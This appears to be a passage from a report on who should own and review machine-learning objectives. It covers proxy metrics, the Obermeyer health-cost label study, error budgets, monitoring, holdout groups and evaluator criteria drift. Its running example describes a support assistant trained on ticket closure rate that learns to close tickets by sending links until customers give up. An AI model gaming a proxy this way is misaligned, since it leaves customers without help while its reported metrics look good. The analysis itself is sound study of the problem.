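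If 90% of closed tickets are solved, a random sample of 200 will usually show between 86% and 94%, so a result below 80% would very rarely be due to chance. Suppose the true share fell steadily by 2.5 percentage points a month, from 90% to 60% over the year. It would reach 80% after four months, and the monthly check would almost certainly have triggered a review by the sixth month. This assumes that customers reply to the survey. If those who gave up don't, the sample will overstate the share solved, and staff would have to read some of the conversations.

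### Rewards, turnover and technical knowledge

Companies often judge product managers by how much they improve their metrics, which gives the managers a reason not to question those metrics. O'Reilly's *What you need to know about product management for AI*, which argues for giving product managers this responsibility, also tells them to show senior management a significant gain and warns that they will undermine their team if "the needle doesn't move". To question the metrics, the support assistant's owner would have to admit that a year of cheaper, faster versions had left more customers without help. Experiments on surrogation have tested whether people paid according to a measure can still distinguish it from the goal it stands for.

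One reply is that others face the same temptation. Zinkevich observes that individuals tend to prefer a single objective they can optimise directly, and that an engineer who has one can enjoy a steady stream of launches. Companies can also limit the owner's control over the evidence. Airbnb and DoorDash automatically add a set of core company metrics to experiments, so a manager cannot leave out an inconvenient one. Square's *Success Metrics for Product Analytics* explains that product managers often have to balance risk and reward, while data scientists, who work with metrics, can bring some neutrality to judging how a change affects the average customer. These safeguards help, but core metrics cover only what the company already measures, and Square's data scientists work inside the product teams whose results they assess.

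Turnover is a more practical worry. O'Reilly's *Practical Skills for The AI Product Manager* acknowledges that in a large company product management "may change hands several times" as a product develops. Airbnb had a similar problem when it designed a storage system for technical measurements. Its engineering teams often exchanged applications, so it organised the system by service instead of by team. A company can likewise attach each register entry to a product and review the entry immediately when its owner leaves. A new manager might find it easier to question the metric, having no past successes to defend. But this only works if someone fills the vacancy and the old owner wrote down more than the metric's formula.

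The hardest objection to answer is that a product manager may not see how the training target differs from the stated goal. Zinkevich gives an example from Google's app store, where a search for "free games" might bring up a joke app. An engineer could add an input that identifies joke apps, but if the model's objective is installs and people install them, the input will not have the desired effect. A product manager would see the bad result but might not know why the fix failed. The mismatch can also be in the *loss function*, the formula that scores a model's errors during training, or in the label, as with the US health-care algorithm that used cost as a proxy for need.

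O'Reilly's answer is that the manager should know the company's data "inside and out", query databases and develop metrics personally. Few people will meet that standard, and Hermann and Gilchrist think it next to impossible to find one person with all the business, statistical and engineering skills that a project needs. In a chart reproduced in Lewis Lin's *Machine Learning PMs*, Ken Kehoe rates the manager's obligation as high when the team defines the problem and its measures of success, but only medium when it gathers and cleans the data. Yet at CarCorp, gaps in the data changed the objective from "a lead that a dealer will finance" to "a credit score above 500".

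It is more realistic to let the product manager decide and give a data scientist the duty to explain the target in plain words, as in the page that Hermann and Gilchrist want the three functions to write together. For the support assistant, they would have to write that two days of silence counts as success. A product manager could object to that without knowing any statistics, but would still depend on the data scientist to recognise that it mattered and include it.

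## The case for data scientists and ML engineers

People who want data scientists and ML engineers to lead on objectives argue that a system's real objective lies in its technical choices, so only those who make the choices can see where that objective departs from the intended one. The support assistant's two-day rule, for example, may be a single line in the code that prepares its training data.

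*Metrics Design*, a chapter of O'Reilly's *Data Science: The Hard Parts*, argues that ideally everyone in an organisation would be good at designing metrics, but data practitioners are best suited to the task: "if not us, who else?" It notes that they constantly calculate, report and try to improve metrics, and that both A/B tests and models depend on having the right outcome metric. This is a weak argument by itself, because being familiar with a metric doesn't make people question it. A better argument is based on what people in each role can see.

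### Choices that set the objective

A model learns from a *label*, the outcome recorded for each past case. Passi and Barocas explain why a wrong label is hard to notice. Teams usually label their test data the same way as their training data, so a good test score shows that the model predicts the label well, but not that it predicts the outcome the label stands for. Anyone who sees only the accuracy report will therefore miss the error.

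The measure a team uses to compare models can also fail to match the intended goal. Guerdan and colleagues interviewed a data scientist who had directed a team that built a tool for scoring school essays from one to six. The team began with the most prominent measure in the research literature, which penalises a prediction more heavily the further it is from the human grader's score. The model that did best on this measure almost never awarded a six, and some students rewrote their essays 30 to 60 times trying to get one. The director switched to a measure that balanced accuracy against giving students some chance of a perfect score. A product manager could have noticed that students were frustrated, but would have had to know how the team compared its models to find the cause.

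Weights and time windows work the same way. Suppose the support assistant's team replaces the closure rate with a score that gives one point for each ticket the assistant closes and subtracts half a point if the customer writes again within a week. An answer that closes the ticket but always brings the customer back within the week still earns half a point, while handing the ticket to a person earns nothing, so training would push the assistant to hand over as few tickets as possible. The one-week window matters too, because a customer who returns on the tenth day doesn't affect the score.

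Data scientists sometimes catch faults that almost no one else would see. Another of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees was building a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and an early version predicted test results with good accuracy. The data scientist then realised that doctors had tested only patients who already looked ill, whereas the clinic would use the model on everybody. The team could not solve this problem and stopped the project.

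### The algorithm that predicted cost

Many US health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and a dedicated nursing team. Places are expensive, so they use software to choose patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one widely used tool's inputs, predictions and objective, along with records of what happened to the patients, a combination outsiders rarely see. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

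The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to calculate a risk score for each patient. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th. The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, but the tool was trained to predict total medical spending in the following year.

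Cost was a reasonable choice in several ways. Sicker people need and receive more care on average, claims data record spending accurately, and the programme existed partly to save money. But patients generate costs only when they get care. Everyone in the study had insurance, yet poorer patients can still lack transport, child care or time off work. The researchers also cite evidence that doctors perceive Black patients differently and that Black patients trust the health system less. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients.

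The study's main test concerns *calibration*, which holds when people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. Let *R* be the risk score, *y* the cost that the model predicted and *z* the health need that the hospital cared about. For cost, the tool passed:

E[*y* | *R*, Black] ≈ E[*y* | *R*, White]

At the median score, for instance, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. For health, it failed:

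E[*z* | *R*, Black] > E[*z* | *R*, White]

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3% more than the average of 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores.

If two equally sick patients will differ in cost, a model that predicts cost correctly must give a lower score to the one who will cost less, so better prediction of cost would not have helped. To estimate the effect on the programme, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it until the two groups were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

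They then trained three models of their own on the hospital's data, changing only the label. For each model, the table shows what the patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
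| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible, and each model predicts the others' outcomes fairly well. Moving from the first label to the last nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group, while the group's share of spending falls by about a quarter. Producing such a table takes a data scientist, but choosing a row means deciding how far the programme is intended to save money and how far to treat illness.

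After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the tool's manufacturer, which repeated it on 3.7 million insured patients. At the same risk scores, Black patients in this larger dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they were still working on a better version for a future release. The paper therefore shows that a new label largely corrected the fault in the data, but not that any hospital had received the correction.

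### Who could have caught it

Cost had been a poor proxy for health needs from the start. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that the US spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, so a review in any year could have found the problem.

The developer was in the best position to look. Its staff knew the label and had good enough data to repeat the analysis once somebody asked. The study doesn't report who chose cost as the label or whether anyone at the company had doubts, but the wider industry gave staff little reason for any. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, including this one, it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A team that used the usual label and did well on the usual test would have thought it was succeeding. Guerdan and colleagues found the same habit on a smaller scale and call it "piggybacking".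 One interviewee proposed predicting whether applicants' college grades would average above 3.0 because other teams working on admissions had done so.

Insurers have claims data, which include diagnoses, so they could have counted illnesses at each level of risk. But they may not have had reliable records of race, and an insurer that mainly wanted to control spending could have looked at the label and seen nothing wrong.

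Hospitals had the best evidence about need, including laboratory results and patients' own reports of their race. Their doctors also reviewed many of the patients whom the tool flagged, but corrected only a little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random from those with similar scores. If the hospital had picked the patients with the worst predicted health at each level of risk, the share would have been 26.9%. Doctors see patients one at a time, so they can't easily notice that the same score means something different for a whole group.

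*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* attributes the failure to gaps in knowledge among several groups. Data scientists may not have realised how unequal access would affect a label based on cost, compliance staff may not have known enough about measures of fairness, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could reflect a lack of treatment. This is a plausible interpretation of the published study, but it doesn't draw on interviews with the people involved.

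The people who caught the error worked in public health, emergency medicine, health policy and a business school, and had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished. They could assess the label as a data scientist would and also knew how American health care treats different patients. Their success supports the claim that someone with technical skills has to examine the label, but it gives no reason to expect a model's builders to do so unprompted.

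### Ideal and actual targets

Two of the researchers later helped turn the lesson into a procedure. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, draw on work with dozens of health-care providers, insurers, technology companies and regulators. They distinguish an algorithm's *ideal target*, which is what it should predict to help with a particular decision, from its *actual target*, the variable it does predict. A mismatch can produce what they call "label choice bias", which they found far more often than the better-known problem of training data that leave some groups out. These are some of their examples:

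| Use | Ideal target | Actual target | How they can differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing patients for extra care | Health needs and likely benefit | Total cost of care | Some patients get less care for the same needs |
| Ranking emergency patients | A condition that needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |
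| Predicting missed appointments | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients cannot get there |
| Predicting new disease | Onset of the disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | Coding varies with doctors and billing practices |

The procedure starts with an inventory of every algorithm the organisation uses or is developing. The definition is broad, covering any quantitative information meant to inform a decision, because staff may not think of a simple score as an algorithm. For each entry, someone writes down the ideal and actual targets side by side. Identifying the actual target can take some investigation. In the *Playbook*'s worked example, the head of a population health team calls a tool a "risk engine" and, when asked which variable it predicts, can only answer "risk". The variable is named in the developer's promotional material.

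The next step is to rank patients by score and plot a measure of the ideal target for each group separately. If one group is consistently sicker at the same score, the organisation should retrain the model on a label closer to the ideal target. If it can't, it should consider suspending or dropping the algorithm. Obermeyer and Nissan's team say that no basic check of a model's performance will reveal that it was trained on the wrong label. A person has to say what the algorithm ought to predict before anyone can test whether it does.

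The plot compares groups, so it can miss a label that is equally inaccurate for every group. If links to a help page left all of the support assistant's customers equally stuck, the lines on the chart would coincide. The written comparison would still expose the problem, because "the customer's problem is solved" and "the customer has said nothing for two days" are plainly different.

The *Playbook* focuses on labels, but it recommends putting a "steward" from the organisation's top management in charge rather than a data scientist. The steward works with a committee that includes clinicians, data scientists, business analysts and ethicists. The steward keeps the inventory up to date, and the steward's team checks the documentation, answers concerns from staff and decides when an algorithm needs an audit. The *Playbook* suggests repeating an audit when the data change or when the algorithm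 is used in a new place or with different patients. It doesn't list a change in what the organisation wants, so anyone adapting the procedure to revisit a system's objectives would have to add that.

There is little evidence of later use, and much of it comes from the *Playbook*'s own team. In slides from one talk, SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias*, the team reports finding bias almost everywhere it looked and being able to fix nearly all of it by retraining on a less biased target. The team also commonly found that nobody knew which algorithms an organisation was using. *Dissecting Algorithmic Bias* from NCQA, a US body that assesses health care quality, repeats the advice about stewards and inventories. The idea of checking the label has spread further. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which its developers tried out on models of hospital readmission, includes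 a question on whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. None of these sources shows how many organisations have appointed a steward, or how often a steward has changed an objective.

### Authority and knowledge of the field

A data scientist who finds a better measure may be unable to get anyone to use it. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues combined several signals to estimate how engaged students were with an online product. Software engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its results contradicted their beliefs about new features, and they asked what it was really measuring. The data scientist thought the combined measure was more valid but went back to a single outcome that colleagues regarded as "hard data". At Facebook, data scientists warned about the effects of the company's engagement metric, but the decision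 was up to senior leaders. *Responsible AI Practices*, Ruster's review of research on responsible AI, lists a lack of power to act among four common barriers.

Supporters can reply that data scientists don't need authority over the goal, as long as they can call a review when the target no longer fits the intent. De Unánue and Sobrino's division of labour, which leaves the choice to the stakeholder, would have suited the cost algorithm well. But the right to call a review achieves little if managers can ignore the result, as they did with the measure of engagement.

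Data scientists may also know too little about the field. A wrong label can look sensible to someone who has never thought about why a sick person might not see a doctor. The usual reply is that data scientists can work with people who know the field. One of Guerdan and colleagues' interviewees, who wanted to identify animals with particular diseases, went through 20 to 30 rounds with a vet, looking for cases that the current definition got wrong and adding rules to correct them. For emergency patients, the *Playbook*'s team asked doctors and nurses to list the conditions they would never want to miss, then translated the list into diagnoses and test results.

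These examples probably make the profession look better than it is, because Guerdan and colleagues interviewed only data scientists who had relevant graduate training or at least a year's experience in health care or education. Even so, several of them set firm minimums for accuracy while tolerating targets that captured the concept imperfectly. One would go ahead with a project only if the model scored at least 0.7 on a common measure of how well it separates cases, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Validity is easier to compromise on because judging it means weighing several kinds of evidence, with no such cut-off. A review led by data scientists could therefore end up focusing on what is easy to count.

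### Seeing the objective as someone else's job

Some technical staff may not want this responsibility. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from companies, universities and open-source projects about the harms their systems might cause. The engineers readily acknowledged these but usually thought people elsewhere should deal with them. One, who built translation demos from existing components, believed the client who deployed the service was ultimately responsible for biased output. Another had no time set aside for such questions in a normal week and took this to mean that considering them wasn't part of the job. An engineer working on body scanning had to answer an ethics questionnaire about the broader product and business as well as the model, and felt that answering the product and business questions would overstep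 his authority.

Widder and Nafus connect these attitudes with *modularity*, the practice of dividing software into self-contained parts so that people can work on one without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat everything outside their own part as somebody else's concern. A data scientist who thinks this way might work carefully on predicting a label without ever asking whether it was the right label to predict.

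The interviews were about harms and ethics guidelines, and many of the engineers made general-purpose tools whose final use they could not foresee. Someone choosing a label for a specific product can see its effects more clearly, but Widder and Nafus found people passing responsibility along even close to the end user. *No One to Blame* (2026) cites their work in arguing that when several roles or teams share responsibility, nobody may be answerable for a bad outcome. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) repeats their finding that people take responsibility only for the components they control.

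One of the interviews also supports the case for technical staff. A client asked an engineer's team to build what it called "object tracking" for a garment factory. The engineer looked through the training videos, saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that the system would record a worker taking a break as doing nothing. She may have been the only person on the project to inspect the data. She and her colleagues gave the work a low priority until the client went away, but they did not formally object.

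Widder and Nafus suggest several ways to change this. Companies could specify which parts of a model's documentation belong to engineers and which to sales, legal or user research staff. Customers could ask their suppliers harder questions and write the answers into contracts. The most demanding option is to give up the modular approach and build software with the people it will affect, as one team did through 19 months of weekly meetings with community health workers about a patient intake form.

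The first option would be the easiest to apply to objectives. A manager could make a named data scientist responsible for keeping the description of the actual target up to date, and give them time to do it. That would help both the engineer who had no time for this work and the one who feared overstepping his authority. But Widder and Nafus warn that problems that don't fit neatly into anyone's role would still go unmentioned inside the company, leaving regulators, journalists and academics to raise them.

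## The case for operations teams, and how far monitoring can detect an outdated objective

The case for involving operations teams is mostly that they can start a review sooner. They watch the live system every day, with alarms that alert them when a measurement crosses a limit and rotas and procedures for responding, whereas product managers and data scientists have to remember to ask whether an objective is still right. A review prompted by an alarm can begin within days, while the next scheduled review may be months away.

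Operations staff would take on two of the five rights and duties: watching the fit between the proxy and the real outcome, and calling a review when the fit gets worse. They wouldn't need to know best what a system is for, because the metric owner would still decide what to do, but could no longer put off the decision.

### The model from site reliability engineering

Site reliability engineering, Google's approach to running large online services, includes a detailed procedure for deciding when a problem is bad enough to interrupt other work. *Implementing SLOs*, a chapter of a Google handbook on the subject, starts with an indicator, usually the share of events that are good, such as the share of a website's requests that succeed. The team then sets a target for the indicator. The formal name for this target is "service level objective", or SLO, but "service target" avoids confusion with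 the objective of a machine learning model.

The target should be below 100%, because perfect reliability is unattainable and a team that insisted on it could never change anything. The gap between the target and 100% is the "error budget". With a target of 99.9% and 3 million requests over four weeks, 3,000 requests can fail before the budget runs out.

Several groups have to accept the target before anyone relies on it. Product managers agree that performance below it would be bad enough for users that engineers should spend time fixing it. Developers agree to reduce the risk to users once the error budget is used up. The people who run the service agree that they can meet the target without burning out. All of them also approve a written policy on what happens when the budget runs out, and if they can't agree on it, they revise the target or the indicator.

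*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets out such a policy for an invented mobile game. If failures over the past four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except fixes for security problems and the most urgent bugs until the service meets its target again. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing the root cause. Disputes go to the chief technology officer. The halt is meant to give the team permission to concentrate on reliability, not to punish it. Managers who might object have already agreed to the halt, so an engineer who raises the alarm doesn't have to win an argument about priorities during a crisis.

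Even in this model, operations teams monitor the service but don't own the target. Google assigns the target to someone with the power to trade new features against reliability, normally the product owner or product manager in a larger organisation. This advice comes from the company that developed the method, and the handbook chapter doesn't compare services that use error budgets with services that don't.

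### A trigger for an objective

The same structure can be applied to the support assistant. The figures in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Element | Online service | Support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | Successful requests as a share of all requests | Tickets truly solved as a share of the closed tickets that staff audit |
| Target | 99.9% | 80% |
| Budget | 1,000 failures per million requests | 1,400 unsolved tickets per 7,000 closed in a month |
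| Who raises the alarm | Operations | Operations |
| Agreed consequence | No releases except urgent fixes | No new versions except urgent fixes, and a refresh of intent within two weeks |
| What ends the halt | The service meets its target again | The metric owner records a decision to keep, change or retire the closure rate |

At launch, the assistant closes 700 tickets a month without solving them, which uses half the budget. A year later it closes 2,800 a month that way, which is twice the budget. The register entry for the closure rate already required a review if fewer than 80% of the audited tickets were solved. The trigger adds a consequence the product manager has accepted in advance. Halting releases suits this case because the new versions were causing the damage.

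How much time the trigger saves depends on how often reviews would otherwise be scheduled. In the steady decline assumed for the register entry, the share of closed tickets that are solved falls to 80% after four months. An audit of 200 tickets a month would have a slightly better than even chance of triggering a review by then, and about a 90% chance by the fifth month. A six-monthly review would come only a month or two later. With a yearly review, the decline would continue until month twelve. The assistant would then close about 11,000 more tickets without solving them than if the company had restored the assistant's launch quality after five months. If the true share stayed at 85%, the audit result would fall below 80% by chance, causing a false alarm, about once every four years.

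A trigger can respond only to what someone measures, so it can't fully replace scheduled reviews. Thurgood's sample policy has a four-week trigger and a date, almost a year after approval, for revisiting the policy itself. Google suggests reviewing a service target as often as every month at first, then quarterly or less often once people trust it. Banking also uses fixed intervals. At a scheduled review of the support assistant, someone could mention that the company now wants a person to call every customer who asks about cancelling, a change that an audit of solved tickets would not show.

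Some events should prompt a review even when no threshold has been crossed and no review is scheduled. Naveed and colleagues recommend reviewing the related baselines, thresholds and alerts whenever a model, data pipeline, prompt, tool or policy changes. A team that releases a new version every few weeks would be reviewing constantly, so it might review the system's intent in full only when policy changes and do a shorter check after other changes.

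The comparison with online services fails when the indicator is poor. Google tells teams to compare their error budget with support tickets. In its example, users filed 40 tickets on a day when the service lost none of its budget, and only five on a day when it lost 10%. Both days deserve investigation. If a service meets its target but customers are unhappy, Google's usual advice is to tighten the target. That makes sense for a website, where more successful requests are nearly always better, but it would be harmful for the closure rate. A team told to close 75% of tickets instead of 70% would have even more reason to send people a link and wait for them to give up. Google's other suggestion, to measure closer to the user, fits this case much better.

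### What monitoring covers in practice

Naveed and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on whether existing monitoring could support such a trigger. Their November 2026 review covers 94 sources on machine learning systems in live use, 37 academic and 57 from grey literature (mostly vendors' websites and preprints). They divide monitoring into six stages and record how much of each stage people still do by hand.

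| Stage | What happens | Who or what does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose metrics and rules, set baselines and thresholds | People choose most metrics and rules; software often helps with baselines and thresholds |
| Observe | Collect logs, inputs and outputs | Mostly software, with some human set-up |
| Detect | Compare the data with thresholds, rules or past data | Mostly software |
| Notify | Send alerts, produce reports, show dashboards | Software sends alerts; people read the dashboards |
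| Analyse | Find the cause and judge how serious it is | Mostly people, with some help from software |
| Respond | Block bad outputs or retrain the model | Software blocks outputs; retraining is fully or partly automatic |

Automation is strongest in the middle stage of the process, detection. An outdated objective is a problem with the first stage, the choice of metric, so better detection only tracks that metric more closely. Automatic responses don't help much either, because retraining makes a failing proxy worse and a filter for harmful answers wouldn't block a polite but unhelpful link to a help page.

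The sources also concentrate on the technical parts of a system, most commonly speed, errors and cost; changes in inputs; safety; and changes in outputs. Fewer cover the effect on users or the business, and only two cover monitoring for concept drift, where the relation between the inputs and the correct answer changes. None covers the whole system, from data preparation to what happens to users. Naveed and colleagues conclude that existing methods are better at finding visible changes than at showing whether those changes do harm.

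Thirty of the review's 94 sources report organisational and skill gaps, including unclear responsibilities and teams that keep ownership to themselves. Only the difficulty of tracing a fault to its cause comes up more often, in 31. Ten sources offer ways to address the organisational gaps, mainly simpler dashboards, documentation and general process guides. These can help a less experienced person understand a monitor, but they don't determine who must act on it. The review's open questions include how to divide responsibility between teams and who may escalate a problem or approve a response. Its figures count mentions in the literature, so they don't measure how many organisations have unclear responsibilities. Vendors also have a reason to write about the problems that their products are supposed to solve.

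There is little evidence that the tools work. Of the 78 sources that present an approach or a tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, 24 test it offline or in controlled conditions, and nine evaluate it in live production. Evidence is scarcest for generative AI, which the support assistant would probably use. Fifty sources cover generative AI, and 33 of those are tool websites. Some of these websites report thousands of customers or billions of monitored outputs, which shows that people use the product but not that it finds the right problems. Researchers who did run evaluations mostly measured technical detection and speed, and rarely measured business outcomes or the effect on the people using the monitor.

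The review did not grade the quality of its sources, so it gives a product page as much weight as a field test. Even so, it weakens the case for simply handing the problem to operations. A team could buy a good monitoring product, respond promptly to every alert and still never compare the closure rate with what happened to customers. Naveed and colleagues want organisations to specify who is responsible for each monitor, who investigates its alerts, and who may change its settings or approve a response. To check an objective, someone also has to arrange to measure the real outcome.

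### Auditing a sample

The simplest such measurement is an audit. Staff take a random sample of cases, find out what actually happened, and compare the result with the proxy. If *p* is the true share of closed tickets that are solved and *n* is the number audited, the usual margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

With a sample of 200 tickets, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way if the true share is 90%, and nearly 7 if it is 60%. A fall from 90% to 60% would therefore be unmistakable, but a fall to 88% could easily be chance. Halving the margin takes four times as many tickets, although the company could also pool several months' results and accept a slower warning.

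The overall figure can hide a serious problem with one kind of ticket. Suppose a tenth of closed tickets concern refunds, and the share of those that are solved falls from 90% to 40% while nothing else changes. The overall share falls only to 85%, which is still above the trigger. The sample would contain about 20 refund tickets, enough to notice such a collapse if someone looked at them separately, but too few to measure a smaller decline. A company that cares particularly about refunds should audit more of them and weight the results so that the extra refund tickets don't skew the overall average.

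Naveed and colleagues recommend auditing both cases that the monitor flagged and cases that it did not, since only the unflagged ones show what it misses. Teams can link both to evidence that arrives later, such as expert reviews, complaints or incident reports, and use the results to learn when the proxy is reliable. Where no such evidence exists, Naveed and colleagues suggest comparing several metrics, which is a weaker check because the metrics can all have the same fault. For example, closure rate, response time and cost per ticket might all look good when customers are giving up.

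Audits are practical for many products. If reading a conversation and contacting the customer takes ten minutes, auditing 200 tickets a month takes about 33 hours. Audits are much harder when the outcome takes years to appear or when the people affected never hear about the decision. An operations team could organise the sampling, but the support staff who handle these tickets would probably be better at judging whether a problem was solved.

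### Keeping a group on the old version

A company can also withhold a change from a randomly chosen *holdout group* for months or years and compare that group with everyone else. For the support assistant, this might mean keeping 5% of customers on the launch version. The company could then measure how much of a decline comes from the new versions, because a difficult season or a faulty product affects both groups. It would still need to audit tickets in each group, because the closure rate would be 70% in both and wouldn't reflect the decline.

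Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected evidence on long experiments at a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Typical experiments on these platforms last between three days and three months, while managers care about results over a quarter or a year. In a few documented cases, the short and the long result pointed in opposite directions:

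- Facebook sent some users only the notifications most relevant to them. They spent less time on the service at first, but more than the comparison group after a year.
- Facebook also removed some penalties for low-quality content, such as clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. These users were more active by most measures after a month and less active after two years.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but above that of a holdout group after three months.

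Most participants thought such reversals were rare and that the published literature exaggerates them because they make interesting stories. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it could not find any experiment in which a clear result in one direction had become a clear result in the other. The three examples all involve the quality of what people see, which an engagement measure can miss in the short term. Participants listed changes to content quality among those more likely to produce reversals, so a team making such changes has more reason to keep a holdout than one adjusting the colour of a button.

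The participants agreed that validating a short-term proxy for a long-term result requires at least some long experiments. During these experiments, engineers must maintain an old version and some users miss out on improvements. Companies also usually stop an experiment early when it is going very badly, so they collect less long-term data on harmful changes than on helpful ones.

### Testing a proxy on past experiments

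Companies that have run many experiments can check how often the proxy would have led them to the right decision. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, using 200 A/B tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, with 1,098 test versions in total. They used a measure's first 14 days to predict its average over 63 days, then compared the conclusions drawn from the predicted and actual averages.

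The 14-day prediction and the 63-day result agreed about 95% of the time. This figure overstates how useful the prediction is, because most versions had no clear effect after two months, so a rule that always answered "no clear effect" would also have agreed most of the time. Of the versions that Netflix would have launched based on the prediction, 79% also passed on the 63-day result. The prediction identified only 65% of all the versions that passed on the 63-day result, but it never recommended one that proved clearly harmful on the same measure. Zhang and colleagues argue that the shorter tests are probably still worthwhile, because a company can run enough extra tests to make up for the successful versions it misses.

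Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, developed a more general method at Google and tried it on 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. Let *L* be a change's true effect on the long-term outcome, *P* its true effect on the proxy, and *P̂* the effect on the proxy that an experiment measures. The measured effect includes random noise with variance *s*². They define the quality of a proxy as

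corr(*L*, *P̂*) = corr(*L*, *P*) / √(1 + *s*² / Var(*P*))

The top of the fraction is larger when the proxy moves with the outcome, and the bottom is larger when the proxy's real movements are small compared with the noise. Suppose one proxy has a true correlation of 0.8 with the outcome but is so noisy that *s*² equals Var(*P*), which gives it a quality of 0.57. A second proxy with a correlation of only 0.6, but a tenth of the relative noise, also scores 0.57. If the experiment has ten times as many users, the noise shrinks and the scores become 0.76 and 0.60. The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment, and a team with few users may reasonably choose one that is less correlated with the outcome but also less noisy.

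This formula also explains how the support assistant's A/B tests failed. The versions did not differ in their effect on the closure rate, so Var(*P*) was close to zero and any difference the company measured was noise. The proxy's quality was also zero, however many customers took part. The company could have discovered this by auditing solved tickets from a few past tests.

Repeating such a calculation every year would show whether a proxy is getting worse, but only if new experiments resemble the old ones. Tripuraneni and colleagues call this a strong assumption, although they found no significant evidence against it in their own data. Sigerson and colleagues report two ways it can fail. A proxy learned from old experiments on notifications can go out of date as the notifications change, and it may mislead a team that applies it to experiments on ranking. Teams can also break the proxy's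 relation to the long-term outcome by pursuing the proxy itself. In one participant's example, activity on day 7 had predicted activity on day 60, but a team could raise day 7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay.

A more basic limit for anyone checking an objective is that these studies treat the long-term business result as the truth. Netflix compared a measure with a later average of the same measure, and 14 of the 63 days were included in both. The standard problem in Sigerson and colleagues' paper is to predict how many people will use a platform daily in six months. Daily use is a sensible goal for a platform, but it is still a proxy for whether people benefit from using it. A statistical test can show that a short-term measure predicts a long-term one, but not that the organisation ought to want the long-term one.

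Participants in the workshop also allowed for judgement in interpreting the estimates. Decision-makers often know, for instance from interviews with users, how a new experiment differs from earlier ones, and Sigerson and colleagues consider it appropriate for them to adjust the estimate. The participants preferred simple proxies they could explain over complicated ones that might be more accurate, because colleagues stop trusting a number when nobody can say why it changed.

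### When the standard itself changes

An audit depends on the auditors knowing what a good result looks like and applying the same standard next month. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) found in *Who Validates the Validators?* that this may not hold. They watched nine practitioners experienced with language models use EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria for judging a model's outputs, writes automatic tests for each criterion, and keeps the tests that best match the user's own "good" or "bad" grades. The supplied task was to extract names, such as those of people and companies, from 100 tweets.

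The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but their criteria changed as they graded, which the researchers call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to pass outputs in which most entries were proper nouns. Others were unsure whether "Nike" should count if it appeared in the tweet only as a hashtag. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," one of them said. Some went back and changed earlier grades. Another twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with earlier grades, despite not thinking it was bad.

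Shankar and colleagues doubt that a longer session would have led people to settle on their criteria, because the participants were adapting their standards to the model's output. Replacing the model could start the process again. The researchers compare the participants to teachers who revise a marking scheme as they discover students' common mistakes. The study was small, each session lasted about an hour, and the participants worked on an assigned task that they would never have to maintain. It did not follow a product in use, so it can't show how much auditors' standards change over a year. One participant did ask how to maintain such tests over time and whether it would mean repeating the whole process.

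Criteria drift makes an audit harder to interpret. Suppose the audited share of solved tickets falls from 90% to 82%. The assistant may have got worse, or the auditors may have stopped accepting correct but hard-to-follow answers after reading many conversations. To tell these apart, the company could mix 50 conversations from launch into every month's batch without telling the auditors. If the old conversations get lower grades than they did at launch, the auditors have become stricter. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a similar test with a fixed set of answers, to check whether a written criterion keeps its meaning while a model trains against it.

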